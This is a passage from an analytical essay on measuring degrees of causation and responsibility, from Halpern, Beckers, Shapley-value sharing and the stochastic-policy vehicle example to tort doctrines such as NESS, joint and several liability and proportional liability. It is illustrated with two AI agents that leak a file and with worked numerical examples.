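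To simplify a model, we delete an arrow, which represents one variable's direct influence on another. The second variable may then take any value that the deleted influence could have given it. In the bottle example, we can delete the arrow from Billy's hit (BH) to the bottle (BS). The equation BS = max(SH, BH), where SH is Suzy's hit, becomes:

BS = 1 if SH = 1  
BS = 0 or 1 if SH = 0

After the deletion, the bottle might have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the deletion leaves no path from it to the bottle.

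A modeller may delete an arrow from one variable to another only if the deletion leaves no other route from the first to the second and removes no dependence that existed in the actual situation. Beckers justifies considering simpler models by noting that investigators are rarely sure of every detail. The model that best fits the evidence may be wrong, and simplified versions remain possible, though they become less plausible as the modeller deletes more arrows.

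In run 1, where both agents sent the file, we can delete the arrow from agent B's message to the loss. The loss then might not have occurred without agent A's message, so agent A's message is a cause. By the same argument, agent B's message is also a cause. In run 2, only agent B's message is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition gives the same results.

### Attaching a degree

None of these definitions provides a degree of causation. Fenton-Glynn asks whether a probability is higher, Twardy and Korb ask whether it is different, and Beckers asks whether the outcome might have been different. Beckers treats moral responsibility in separate work and leaves a probabilistic version of the 2025 definition of causation for later.

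We could compute a score from Beckers's deletions, although Beckers does not propose one. Let k be the smallest number of arrows that we must delete before the outcome depends on the act. Then k is 1 in run 1, 5 in the 11–0 vote and 0 in the 6–5 vote, so in these cases 1/(k + 1) gives the same scores as Chockler and Halpern's rule.

If we attach 1/(k + 1) to Fenton-Glynn's definition, where k is again the number of facts that the contingency changes, the score doesn't reflect how much the cause raised the probability. Suppose the neighbour's chances of a cold really were 0.2 without the spraying and 0.3 with it. The spraying raised the probability without any change to other facts, so k = 0 and the spraying scores 1. A lightning strike that raises the chance of a fire from 0 to 1 also scores 1. Counting Beckers's deletions instead gives the spraying the same score, because the neighbour might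 have stayed healthy without it and no deletion is necessary. Chockler and Halpern's average over hidden immunity at least reflected the small size of the effect.

The score also stops distinguishing an 11–0 victory from a 6–5 victory, which it was designed to do. Suppose each of eleven voters was equally likely to choose either candidate. A vote for Mr. B raises his chance of winning from 0.377 to 0.623 without any change to the other votes, so every winning voter in either election has k = 0 and scores 1. Counting changes is informative in a deterministic model because a vote makes no difference until enough other votes have changed. When the other votes are still uncertain, almost every vote makes some difference without any changes, so the count is almost always zero.

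The best reply is to weight the score by the size of the increase:

score = (P(φ | do(X = x, W = w)) − P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w))) / (k + 1)

using whichever contingency that satisfies the definition gives the highest result. When an act makes the difference for certain, the increase is 1 and we get the original score back. The spraying now scores 0.1 and the lightning 1. A voter scores about 0.25 in the 11–0 election and 1 in the 6–5 election.

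The weighted score gives an odd result for Corleone. With Turk held back, his order raised the chance of death by 0.45, so he scores 0.45. He would score less if he had hired a worse shot. But Sonny did kill McCluskey, so Sonny's usual aim seems a poor reason to reduce Corleone's share in the death. Dividing the increase by the probability of death with the act corrects this. Corleone then scores 0.45/0.45 = 1, and the spraying scores 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, the figure Chockler and Halpern reached by assuming hidden immunity.

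For the leaked file, both versions of the weighting give the same scores. Before either agent acted, the chance of a loss would have risen from 0.1 to 1 if agent A sent the file, and from 0.5 to 1 if agent B did. In run 1, agent A therefore scores 0.9 and agent B scores 0.5, compared with 1/2 each under the 2004 rule. In run 2, agent A scores 0, and agent B scores 1 because we can hold fixed that agent A did not send the file. The run 1 scores add up to 1.4, so they are not shares of the loss. They also have the same weakness as blame for an act, since agent A's 0.9 depends only on agent B's reliability.

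Fenton-Glynn and Beckers do not propose a weighted score in these papers, though Beckers notes that Dominik Janzing and colleagues measured causal influence by deleting arrows in a similar way.

Anyone defending such a score would also have to say what to compare the act with. In one of Fenton-Glynn's examples, a patient's chance of recovery is 0.1 with no medicine, 0.9 with one dose and 0.5 with two. The doctor gives two doses and the patient recovers. Two doses raised the chance of recovery by 0.4 compared with none and lowered it by 0.4 compared with one. Fenton-Glynn concludes that a claim about causes is incomplete without a specified alternative.

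The same goes for the settings of an AI agent. If a company ran Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support agent at temperature 1 and the agent wrongly denied a refund, that setting raised the chance of the denial by 0.018 compared with temperature 0.5 and lowered it by 0.06 compared with temperature 2.

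## The third view: divide the probability of harm among the agents

We can start from the probability of the harm and divide it among the agents, instead of starting from a cause and attaching a probability to it. An agent's share depends on how much risk it added, so we don't have to count how many other facts would need to change.

### Comparing an act with its alternatives

With only one agent there is nothing to divide, and the task is to measure the risk that its act added. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act with everything else the agent could have done. For an act a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, they first calculate

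δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

δ is the amount by which a made φ more likely than a′ would have. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill six people if a bystander does nothing. If the bystander pulls a lever, the first five will still die, but the sixth person's chance of dying will fall to 0.2. If the bystander does nothing, δ is 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

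They then allow for the cost of the alternative. Suppose that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and that he did nothing. Here δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore multiply δ by

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the cost of an act and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The modeller chooses N, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result over all the alternatives.

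For example, suppose a company runs an AI agent that leaks files in 4% of jobs. A safer agent would leak them in 1% of jobs but cost $2,000 more. If N is $10,000, the company's degree of blameworthiness for a leak is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024.

As with the degree of blame, the probabilities can be the agent's own beliefs or those it should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the beliefs the agent should have had in the case of a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive. Either way, the calculation uses only what someone could have known before acting. It does not require that the act caused the harm, or even that the harm occurred. For moral responsibility, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a test of actual causation and a separate definition of intention.

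In the leaked file example, if not sending the file has no drawback, the blameworthiness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for agent A's act of sending and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for agent B's. These equal the probability-weighted scores for run 1 and have the same flaw, since each depends only on the other agent's reliability. If both agents always leaked the file, both acts would score 0 even though the file would leak every time.

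Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), finds this result unacceptable in a case with two assassins. They shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. By their own beliefs, neither made the death any more likely, so on this view nobody is responsible for it.

Braham and van Hees had proposed asking whether an agent could have acted in a way less likely to *cause* the harm. That works for the assassins, but Beckers shows that it fails for a bomb with two switches. The second assassin turns on one switch, which guarantees an explosion. If the second assassin had left it off, the bomb would have exploded only if the first assassin had turned on the other switch, which the second assassin thought 60% likely. Because of the wiring, however, turning the switch on had a 40% chance of causing the explosion, and leaving it off had a 60% chance. The second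 assassin chose the act less likely to cause an explosion, yet made an explosion certain and is plainly responsible.

Beckers therefore gives priority to the probability of the harm and uses the probability of causing it as a second test. An agent whose act caused the harm is responsible if an alternative would have made the harm less likely. The agent is also responsible if an alternative would have left the harm equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is

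(increase in the probability of the harm) + α × (increase in the probability of causing it)

where α sets the relative weight of the two increases, and a negative second increase counts as 0. The comparison is with the alternative that makes the harm least likely. If there are several, it is with the one least likely to cause the harm. An agent whose act did not cause the harm scores 0.

Each of the two assassins now scores α instead of 0. With the true probabilities for the leaked file, in run 1 agent A scores 0.9 + α and agent B scores 0.5 + α. In run 2, agent B again scores 0.5 + α, while agent A scores 0 because it sent nothing. The degree therefore combines the risk an agent created with what actually happened. But Beckers does not fix the value of α. If α is 1, the run 1 scores are 1.9 and 1.5, which can rank the two agents but cannot be used as shares of one loss.

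### Blaming the group first

The assassins' problem gets worse as the group grows. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of the fishermen overfish, the fish will die out. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice hardly affects the probability that the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, even though together they wiped out the fish.

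Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed this problem in their own paper. They suggested treating the fishermen as a single agent, which would have a blameworthiness close to 1, and then using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern also blame the group first, but divide the blame with the Shapley value.

They first work out how blameworthy each possible subgroup is. This depends on how far its members could have lowered the chance of harm by coordinating, and on how hard coordinating would have been. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, coordination would have been nearly impossible, so the group would have little blame. If a few of them could easily have arranged fines for overfishing, that subgroup would have a great deal of blame.

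To find the Shapley value, we imagine the members joining the group one at a time. Each new member changes the group's total, and a member's share is the average change it makes over all possible orders of joining. If v(J) is the total for a group J and there are n members altogether, the share of member i is

Σ [ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(J with i) − v(J))

where the sum runs over every group J that does not contain i. With two members, this is simply the average of what a member adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second.

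Friedenberg and Halpern justify using the Shapley value with three requirements. The members' shares must add up to the whole group's blame. Renaming the members must not change anyone's share. If a member adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in a second, its share must be at least as large in the first. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

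Someone who dislikes the result must therefore reject one of the requirements. Friedenberg and Halpern think that the philosopher David Cooper would reject the first. Cooper compared a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and cannot be divided among the ingredients. That may be true of moral blame, but wrongdoers who owe money for a single loss eventually have to divide the debt. Even under joint and several liability, Friedenberg and Halpern expect degrees of blame to matter when the defendant who paid seeks part of the money from the others. They also cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to tort cases in which the damage from each act depended on earlier acts, and found that it fitted some existing case law.

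Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members, including member 1, vote no, and the bill fails. Member 1 thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that if n members applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, everyone's chance of voting yes would rise by 5n percentage points. Pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's probability of passing by 0.453, and after an allowance for cost the group's blameworthiness is 0.390. Member 1's share is 0.073 if switching to yes would have cost member 1 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500.

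Member 6 had the same beliefs as member 1 but voted yes, and still gets a share of 0.022. Member 6 did nothing to defeat the bill but could have pressed the others to support it. A measure based on what agents could have prevented can therefore assign responsibility to an agent whose own action was blameless.

### The case against counting the smallest change

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also use the Shapley value. They prefer it because Chockler and Halpern's count ignores how many different sets of changes would make an event decisive.

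One of their examples resembles the prisoner case discussed earlier. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun. The prisoner is certain to survive only if guard 3 doesn't fire and either guard 1 doesn't load or guard 2 doesn't fire. The smallest groups that can prevent the death are therefore guards 1 and 3, and guards 2 and 3. Every guard belongs to one of these pairs, so counting the smallest change gives each guard a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

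But guard 3 belongs to both groups and needs only one of the other guards, while guards 1 and 2 can do nothing without guard 3. The Shapley value therefore gives guard 3 a larger share. The guards can join in six orders. Guard 3 completes a successful group in four of them, and guards 1 and 2 each do so in one, so the shares are 2/3 for guard 3 and 1/6 each for guards 1 and 2.

The gap can be much larger. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) considers how to divide responsibility among the states of a computer system. One state might belong to a single set of three changes that would fix a failure, and another to hundreds of sets of four. A measure based only on the smallest set ranks the first state higher, while the Shapley value ranks the second higher. The Shapley ranking is probably more useful to an engineer deciding which part of a system to repair.

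The shares of 2/3 and 1/6 are Shapley values that describe the guards' power before anyone acts. Baier and colleagues also calculate shares for a particular run. If guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 fires, guard 3 could still have prevented the death and so gets all the responsibility. For the firing squad with one live bullet, the shares before and after the shooting match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively.

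The two approaches disagree about Suzy and Billy, who threw rocks at the same bottle. Chockler and Halpern give Billy 0 because Suzy's rock arrived first. Baier and colleagues give each child 1/2. They let only players' decisions change, and Billy's rock missing the bottle was not a decision. They argue that if two assassins fired without knowing about each other, we would hold both responsible, even if physics determined whose bullet arrived first. On this view, two AI agents that both sent the file would get equal shares regardless of which message arrived first. Equal shares make sense as a judgment on how the agents behaved, but they don't take into account the timestamps that would show which message did the damage.

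Baier and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley shares also cannot be compared from one case to another. In a 7–4 vote, any two of the seven winning voters could have reversed the result by switching, so the seven have equal shares. Their paper puts each share at 1/4, but seven equal shares that add up to 1 must be 1/7 each. Like the weighted averages of Triantafyllou and colleagues, these shares reflect only how many voters divide the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's score of 1/2 for each winning voter measures how close that voter came to being decisive.

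### Two vehicles in the snow

In the guards example, a group either can or cannot prevent the death, but when agents act randomly, a group may only be able to make the harm less likely. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes how to handle chance by making a group's total a probability instead of 0 or 1.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides the probability of harm among agents with stochastic policies. In its example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in snow. Each can brake or not, and they crash unless at least one stops. Even if it brakes, vehicle 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2, and vehicle 2 with probability 0.6. In fact, neither brakes, and they crash.

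To find a group's total, Mu and Najib let its members keep their actual policies and assume that everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely. Here, everyone else would brake:

- If neither vehicle keeps its actual policy, both brake, and they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- If only vehicle 1 keeps its policy, vehicle 2 brakes, and they crash with probability 0.6.
- If only vehicle 2 keeps its policy, vehicle 1 brakes, and they crash with probability 0.2.
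- If both keep their policies, they crash with probability 1.

Each vehicle's share is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64  
vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88. Neither vehicle is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because the risk would still have been 0.12 if both had braked. If both vehicles brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0.

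We can get the same numbers by Halpern's method of averaging over contexts, which Baier, Funke and Majumdar suggest combining with the Shapley value. The hidden fact is whether each vehicle could have stopped. That gives four possible road conditions, and we can calculate both the Shapley shares and Chockler and Halpern's scores in each:

| Who could have stopped | Probability | Shapley share, vehicle 1 | Shapley share, vehicle 2 | 2004 score, vehicle 1 | 2004 score, vehicle 2 |
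|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vehicles | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vehicle 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vehicle 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither vehicle | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If both vehicles could have stopped, either could have prevented the crash by braking. Each failure to brake is then a but-for cause with a score of 1, while the Shapley value splits one unit of responsibility between the vehicles. The two methods agree in the other three conditions, so the differences between 0.64 and 0.8 and between 0.24 and 0.4 come entirely from the 0.32 chance that both vehicles could have stopped.

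The averages match Mu and Najib's shares because braking is the best choice in every road condition. Suppose braking worked only on snow and swerving only on ice. The average over conditions is calculated as if the driver could choose the right action for each surface. A driver who couldn't see the surface would have to pick one action and would do worse than that, so the two calculations would usually give different results.

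The table shows two separate disagreements. The first is whether to count the changes needed to make an act decisive or to average each agent's added contribution. The second is whether to assess one run or the policy that produced it. Both methods in the table can assess either a run or a policy. If an inspection after the crash showed that only vehicle 1 could have stopped, both would give vehicle 1 a value of 1 and vehicle 2 a value of 0. Someone can therefore accept the Shapley value and still insist on applying it to what actually happened. Mu and Najib apply it to the policies, although they call their measure retrospective.

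Their measure also lets an agent benefit from being less capable. Vehicle 1 has the larger share, as Mu and Najib intend, because it had a better chance of stopping. But suppose the maker of vehicle 2 had improved its grip so that it failed to stop with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. If neither vehicle braked, each would have a share of 0.48, so the maker would have doubled its vehicle's share from 0.24 by making it safer. Similarly, an AI agent that cannot check whether a recipient is authorised would get a smaller share than one that can but doesn't. To avoid this, the modeller would have to treat the decision to release a less capable agent as a separate action.

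Braking more often does lower a vehicle's share. If vehicle 1 brakes half the time and vehicle 2 never does, vehicle 1's share falls from 0.64 to 0.32. Mu and Najib use this property to design agents that subtract a multiple of their responsibility from their expected reward when choosing a policy. The larger the multiple, the more reward an agent will give up to avoid responsibility.

### Dividing the risk of a leak

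For the leaked file, the best that an agent outside the group can do is never send it. The chance of a loss is then 0 if neither agent keeps its actual policy, 0.5 if only agent A does, 0.1 if only agent B does, and 0.55 if both do. The shares are

agent A: ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.55 − 0.1) = 0.475  
agent B: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.075

These equal the expected degrees of responsibility from the first view, because the two methods agree in every possible run. If only one agent sends the file, it gets 1 under both methods. If both send it, each gets 1/2.

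The Shapley shares and the expected scores differ in the version where each message contains half of a password. When both agents send their halves, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 instead of 1. Each agent's Shapley share is therefore 0.025, and the shares add up to 0.05, the chance of a loss, whereas the expected scores added up to twice that. Shapley shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, so they are better suited than expected scores to dividing it.

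These shares also give vendors credit for reducing risk, unlike blame for an act. If agent A's vendor halved its chance of leaking to 0.25, its share would halve to 0.2375. But a vendor's share can also rise or fall because of another company's safety work. Agent B's share would rise from 0.075 to 0.0875, because one message is enough to cause the loss and agent B would more often be the only leaker. In the snow example, vehicle 2's share falls from 0.24 to 0.16 when vehicle 1 starts braking half the time, because a crash requires both vehicles to fail.

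The more serious difficulty arises in run 2, in which only agent B sent the file. Dividing responsibility according to the agents' policies would give agent A 86% of it, although agent A sent nothing, because its policy accounts for 0.475 of the 0.55 chance of a loss. Applying the Shapley value to the run itself would give agent B all the responsibility.

The best defence of the 86% is that agent A was equally dangerous in both runs. It leaked in run 1 and not in run 2 only because of a random number, and a lucky draw does not make its vendor more careful. The two methods also give the same totals over many jobs. Over 1,000 jobs, we would expect 450 leaks by agent A alone, 50 by agent B alone and 50 by both. If each leak carries one unit of responsibility, dividing each unit according to what happened gives agent A 475 units and agent B 75, and so does dividing each unit 86% to 14%.

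But courts decide individual cases, such as the loss of the file in run 2. Agent A's vendor could reply that nothing its agent did contributed to that loss. This would normally be a strong answer to a negligence claim, which requires that the breach caused the harm. Policy shares are easier to defend for purposes that cover many runs, such as setting insurance premiums.

Calculating policy shares also requires more evidence than a record of what happened. With 30 agents there are more than a billion groups, each with its own probability of harm, although sampling the orders in which agents join a group can reduce the work. The probabilities would have to come from testing the agents or replaying their runs. For every group, someone must also decide what the other agents could have done instead. Mu and Najib assume that these agents would do whatever minimises the harm, which seems reasonable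 for vehicles that can only brake or not brake. If the vehicles could also have stayed in the garage, nearly all of the risk would count as avoidable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's allowance for cost would help here, but Mu and Najib's responsibility shares don't include one.

### Responsibility when no harm follows

Measures based on probability can express an agent's responsibility in several ways. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of causal responsibility. An agent has active responsibility if its conduct made an initially avoidable outcome unavoidable for the others. It has passive responsibility if acting differently, with everyone else's actions fixed, would have prevented the outcome. It has contributive responsibility if it was a necessary member of a group whose actions together produced the outcome.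 In run 1, both agents have active and contributive responsibility for the leak, but neither has passive responsibility, because the other's message would still have caused the loss.

Mu and Oren then measure each kind in three ways. The proportional measure counts the possible histories with the relevant property, and the probabilistic measure adds up their probabilities. The two differ in the leaked file example, where three of the four possible histories end in a loss but their total probability is only 0.55.

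Their third measure uses entropy, here meaning how fast the number of suitable histories grows as the histories get longer. They introduce it because probabilities can stop being informative over long periods. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time. Its chance of succeeding at every step forever is zero, but so is its chance of succeeding at least once in every hundred steps forever. The second requirement is much easier to meet, and the entropy measure reflects this. When Mu and Oren tried the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player defected a quarter of the time, the measures gave different results. An investigator who reports a "degree of responsibility" would therefore have to specify both the kind of responsibility and the measure.

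All these measures concern responsibility for a particular outcome. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) argue that creating a substantial risk can itself be the undesirable outcome, whether or not the harm follows. They point out that the law already has endangerment offences, such as leaving a firearm where a child can reach it.

In one of Gladyshev and colleagues' examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. A healthcare agent can choose treatment A, B or C, which would lower that chance to 55%, 30% or 10%. Under the usual definition, the agent is responsible for the death only if it could have prevented it. No treatment guarantees survival, so the agent is never responsible under this definition. They think it is reasonable to blame the agent for choosing A or B when C was available, even if the patient survives.

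But requiring the safest option can be too strict. In another example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up would increase the risk to 0.005%, and stopping in a parking lot would reduce it to 0. If the car must always take the safest option, it must stop. Gladyshev and colleagues define another kind of responsibility, for increasing the existing risk. The car would have this responsibility only if it sped up. By that standard, the healthcare agent would not be responsible for choosing treatment A, because the treatment lowers the risk from 60% to 55%.

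They express these ideas in a formal logic that a computer can check efficiently. The logic can also represent what an agent knew, such as the healthcare agent's knowledge that treatment C would lower the risk to 10%. The definitions give a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, but they specify what the agent's conduct should be compared with, which the numerical measures often leave to the modeller.

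The choice of standard matters in the earlier example, where a company cut its leak rate from 8% to 4% by replacing its AI agent. If the standard is whether the company increased the risk, it is not responsible even if the new agent leaks a file. If the standard is the safest available option, and the company could have used an agent with a 1% leak rate, it is responsible even if no file ever leaks.

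## The fourth view: liability should not follow a degree of causation

The first three views disagree about how to grade an agent's contribution to a harm, but many lawyers would object to using any such grade to decide who is liable. In tort, causation is mostly a yes-or-no requirement. A defendant who caused the loss, was at fault and has no defence can owe the whole amount, however many others also caused it. Liable defendants then divide that amount among themselves according to fault, contract or statute.

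Chockler and Halpern concede much of this. They accept that in tort law it is sometimes inappropriate to assign a wrongdoer a degree of responsibility below 1, or to assign two wrongdoers different degrees.

### The NESS test

Legal scholars answer the puzzle of the two fires with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and Richard Wright gave it its name and present form. Under the test, a fact is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. Halpern considers NESS perhaps the legal test closest to his own definition of causation.

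In run 1, both agents sent the file. Agent A's message, a working mail server and an outsider who opened the message were together enough for the loss. The other two conditions would not have been enough without the message, so agent A's message is a cause. Agent B's message is a cause for the same reason. In an 11–0 vote, any six votes are enough to win, and each of the six is needed for that set to be enough, so all eleven voters are causes.

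The test needs an extra condition when one cause keeps another from taking effect. If one person shoots a victim dead and a second person then shoots the body, the second shot seems to belong to a sufficient set too. Wright excludes it by requiring that the causal process actually ran its course. *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) uses the New York case *People v. Dlugash* as an example. Bush shot the victim first, and Dlugash fired several more shots when the victim was probably already dead. The courts found Dlugash guilty only of attempted murder.

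Chockler and Halpern guess that a court would hold Billy partly responsible for the broken bottle, even though Suzy's rock hit it first and his degree of responsibility is 0. That seems doubtful in a claim for damages, because tort law, unlike criminal law, has no general liability for attempts.

NESS gives the same result for a voter in an 11–0 election as for one in a 6–5 election, whereas the 2004 score was meant to distinguish them. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have shown how to derive degrees from NESS, but a court that only needs to know whether a defendant passed the threshold has no use for them.

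### Causes that carry no liability

Someone whose act clearly caused a harm may still not be liable for it. Liability has other requirements, such as fault, and the causal link must also be legally relevant. *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) models this last requirement with three defences that Wright identified, each of which can excuse a person who caused the harm.

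One defence is that the claimant would have been no better off if nobody had done wrong. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a railway's fire merged with another of unknown origin and destroyed the claimant's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said the railway would escape liability if it proved the other fire had a natural origin.

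This rule would affect liability in run 1. Suppose agent A's vendor was careless, while agent B's vendor took every reasonable precaution. Agent A's vendor could argue that the file would have leaked anyway through no one's fault, and the owner might recover nothing from either vendor. If both vendors were careless, each could owe the full $100,000. Chockler and Halpern's score is 1/2 for each agent in both cases, because it does not depend on whether the other cause was wrongful.

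The next defence is a superseding cause, meaning a later and highly unexpected event without which the harm would not have happened. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline, and three hours later a man lit the vapour with a match. The court held that the railway would not be liable for the explosion if he had acted maliciously. A vendor might raise the same defence when an attacker hides instructions in a document for its agent to read, but would struggle to call the attack highly unexpected because such attacks are well known.

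Wright's last defence excludes liability for harms that did not result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a vehicle that had reached that spot at that moment only because its driver was speeding. The speeding was a but-for cause of the injury, so its degree of responsibility would be 1, yet the court treated the connection between them as a coincidence. Wright's defence would apply because speed limits are not meant to protect drivers from falling trees.

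Some writers on law and economics, among them William Landes and Richard Posner, would add that a cause matters only if it made the harm more likely beforehand. Pisano and colleagues give the example of someone who sends goods by rail because rail is safer than road. A train crash then destroys the goods. Choosing rail caused the loss but lowered the risk, so the sender would not be liable.

The law can also impose full liability for a harm that was very unlikely. A defendant who punches a haemophiliac, expecting to cause a bruise, may be liable for the death that follows, because a wrongdoer is responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. The defendant's degree of blame for the death would be close to 0 under any reasonable set of prior beliefs.

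### Who owes the whole loss

Under joint and several liability, each liable defendant owes the claimant the entire loss. The claimant can collect it from any of them but cannot collect more than the total. A defendant who pays can then seek contributions from the others. This is why the owner of the bottle could recover all $100 from Suzy when Billy had no money.

Suppose both vendors were careless in run 1 and agent B's vendor is bankrupt. The file's owner can still recover $100,000 from agent A's vendor. If each vendor instead owed only its agent's score multiplied by the loss, the owner would receive $50,000 and bear the rest. The choice between the two rules depends largely on who should bear the loss when a wrongdoer cannot pay, which a causal model does not address.

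The traditional rule can be harsh on a rich defendant who was only slightly at fault, and many American states have limited or abolished it. Florida's comparative fault statute makes each defendant in most negligence and product cases pay only its own percentage of the damages, which is based on fault and not on causation alone.

Courts do divide some losses by causation. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), the English Court of Appeal upheld an award of 75% of the damages against one of several employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos dust. He had asbestosis, which gets worse with each exposure, so the dust at the other employers had contributed to the harm. If agent A leaked the records of 900 customers and agent B leaked those of 100 others, a court could separate the two losses in the same way, but it could not divide the loss from a single secret that both agents revealed.

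### How courts deal with chance

When nobody knows whether an act made the difference, civil courts usually require proof that it more likely than not did. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy hurt his hip in a fall and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the resulting disability was already inevitable and awarded a quarter of the damages for the lost 25% chance of recovery. The House of Lords reversed the award. It treated the disability as certain because it had probably been inevitable, so the boy received nothing for it.

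Courts sometimes apply this standard to statistics by asking whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. If the risk was p₀ without the exposure and p₁ with it, and the exposure never protected anyone, the probability that it made the difference to someone who fell ill is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This is more than 1/2 exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. A US appeals court applied the rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, which the families did not have.

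Some courts avoid the threshold by treating the lost chance itself as the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The patient would probably have died in any case, but the Washington Supreme Court allowed the claim to go to a jury. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where the chance had fallen from 42% to 25%. American courts that accept the doctrine mostly confine it to medical negligence.

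Proportional liability instead makes a defendant pay damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. In the leading American case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer proved that it could not have made the pills.

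English law reached a similar rule in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it added that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months, making each employer liable for the full amount. The Supreme Court then held in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) that an employer owed full damages for mesothelioma even though it had raised the worker's risk by only 18%.

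These rules give very different results in the insecticide example, where spraying raises the chance of a $300 cold from 20% to 30% and the probability that it caused a given cold is 1/3:

| Rule | Payment to a neighbour with a cold | Total for 100 neighbours, of whom 30 catch colds |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, or doubling of risk | $0 | $0 |
| Loss of chance | $30 | $900 |
| Proportional liability | $100 | $3,000 |

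The middle row uses the formula that the highest court in Massachusetts adopted in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), which multiplies the loss by the fall in the claimant's chances. The neighbour's chance of staying healthy fell from 80% to 70%, so the award is a tenth of $300, or $30. This equals the expected cost of the spraying to each neighbour before anyone fell ill. But if only the 30 people with colds can sue, they recover just $900 in total. The spraying caused 10 of those colds, at a cost of $3,000, and only proportional liability makes Joe pay that amount.

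Proportional liability also produces larger errors in individual cases. It gives the 10 real victims $200 too little each and the other 20 claimants $100 too much each, for a total error of $4,000. The threshold rule errs only by denying the 10 victims $300 each, a total of $3,000. A judge who cares most about getting each case right can therefore defend the threshold, while someone who wants Joe to face the true cost of spraying will prefer proportional liability. The threshold can also make a defendant pay too much. If spraying raised the risk to 45%, all 45 sick neighbours would recover in full, and Joe would pay $13,500 for $7,500 of harm.

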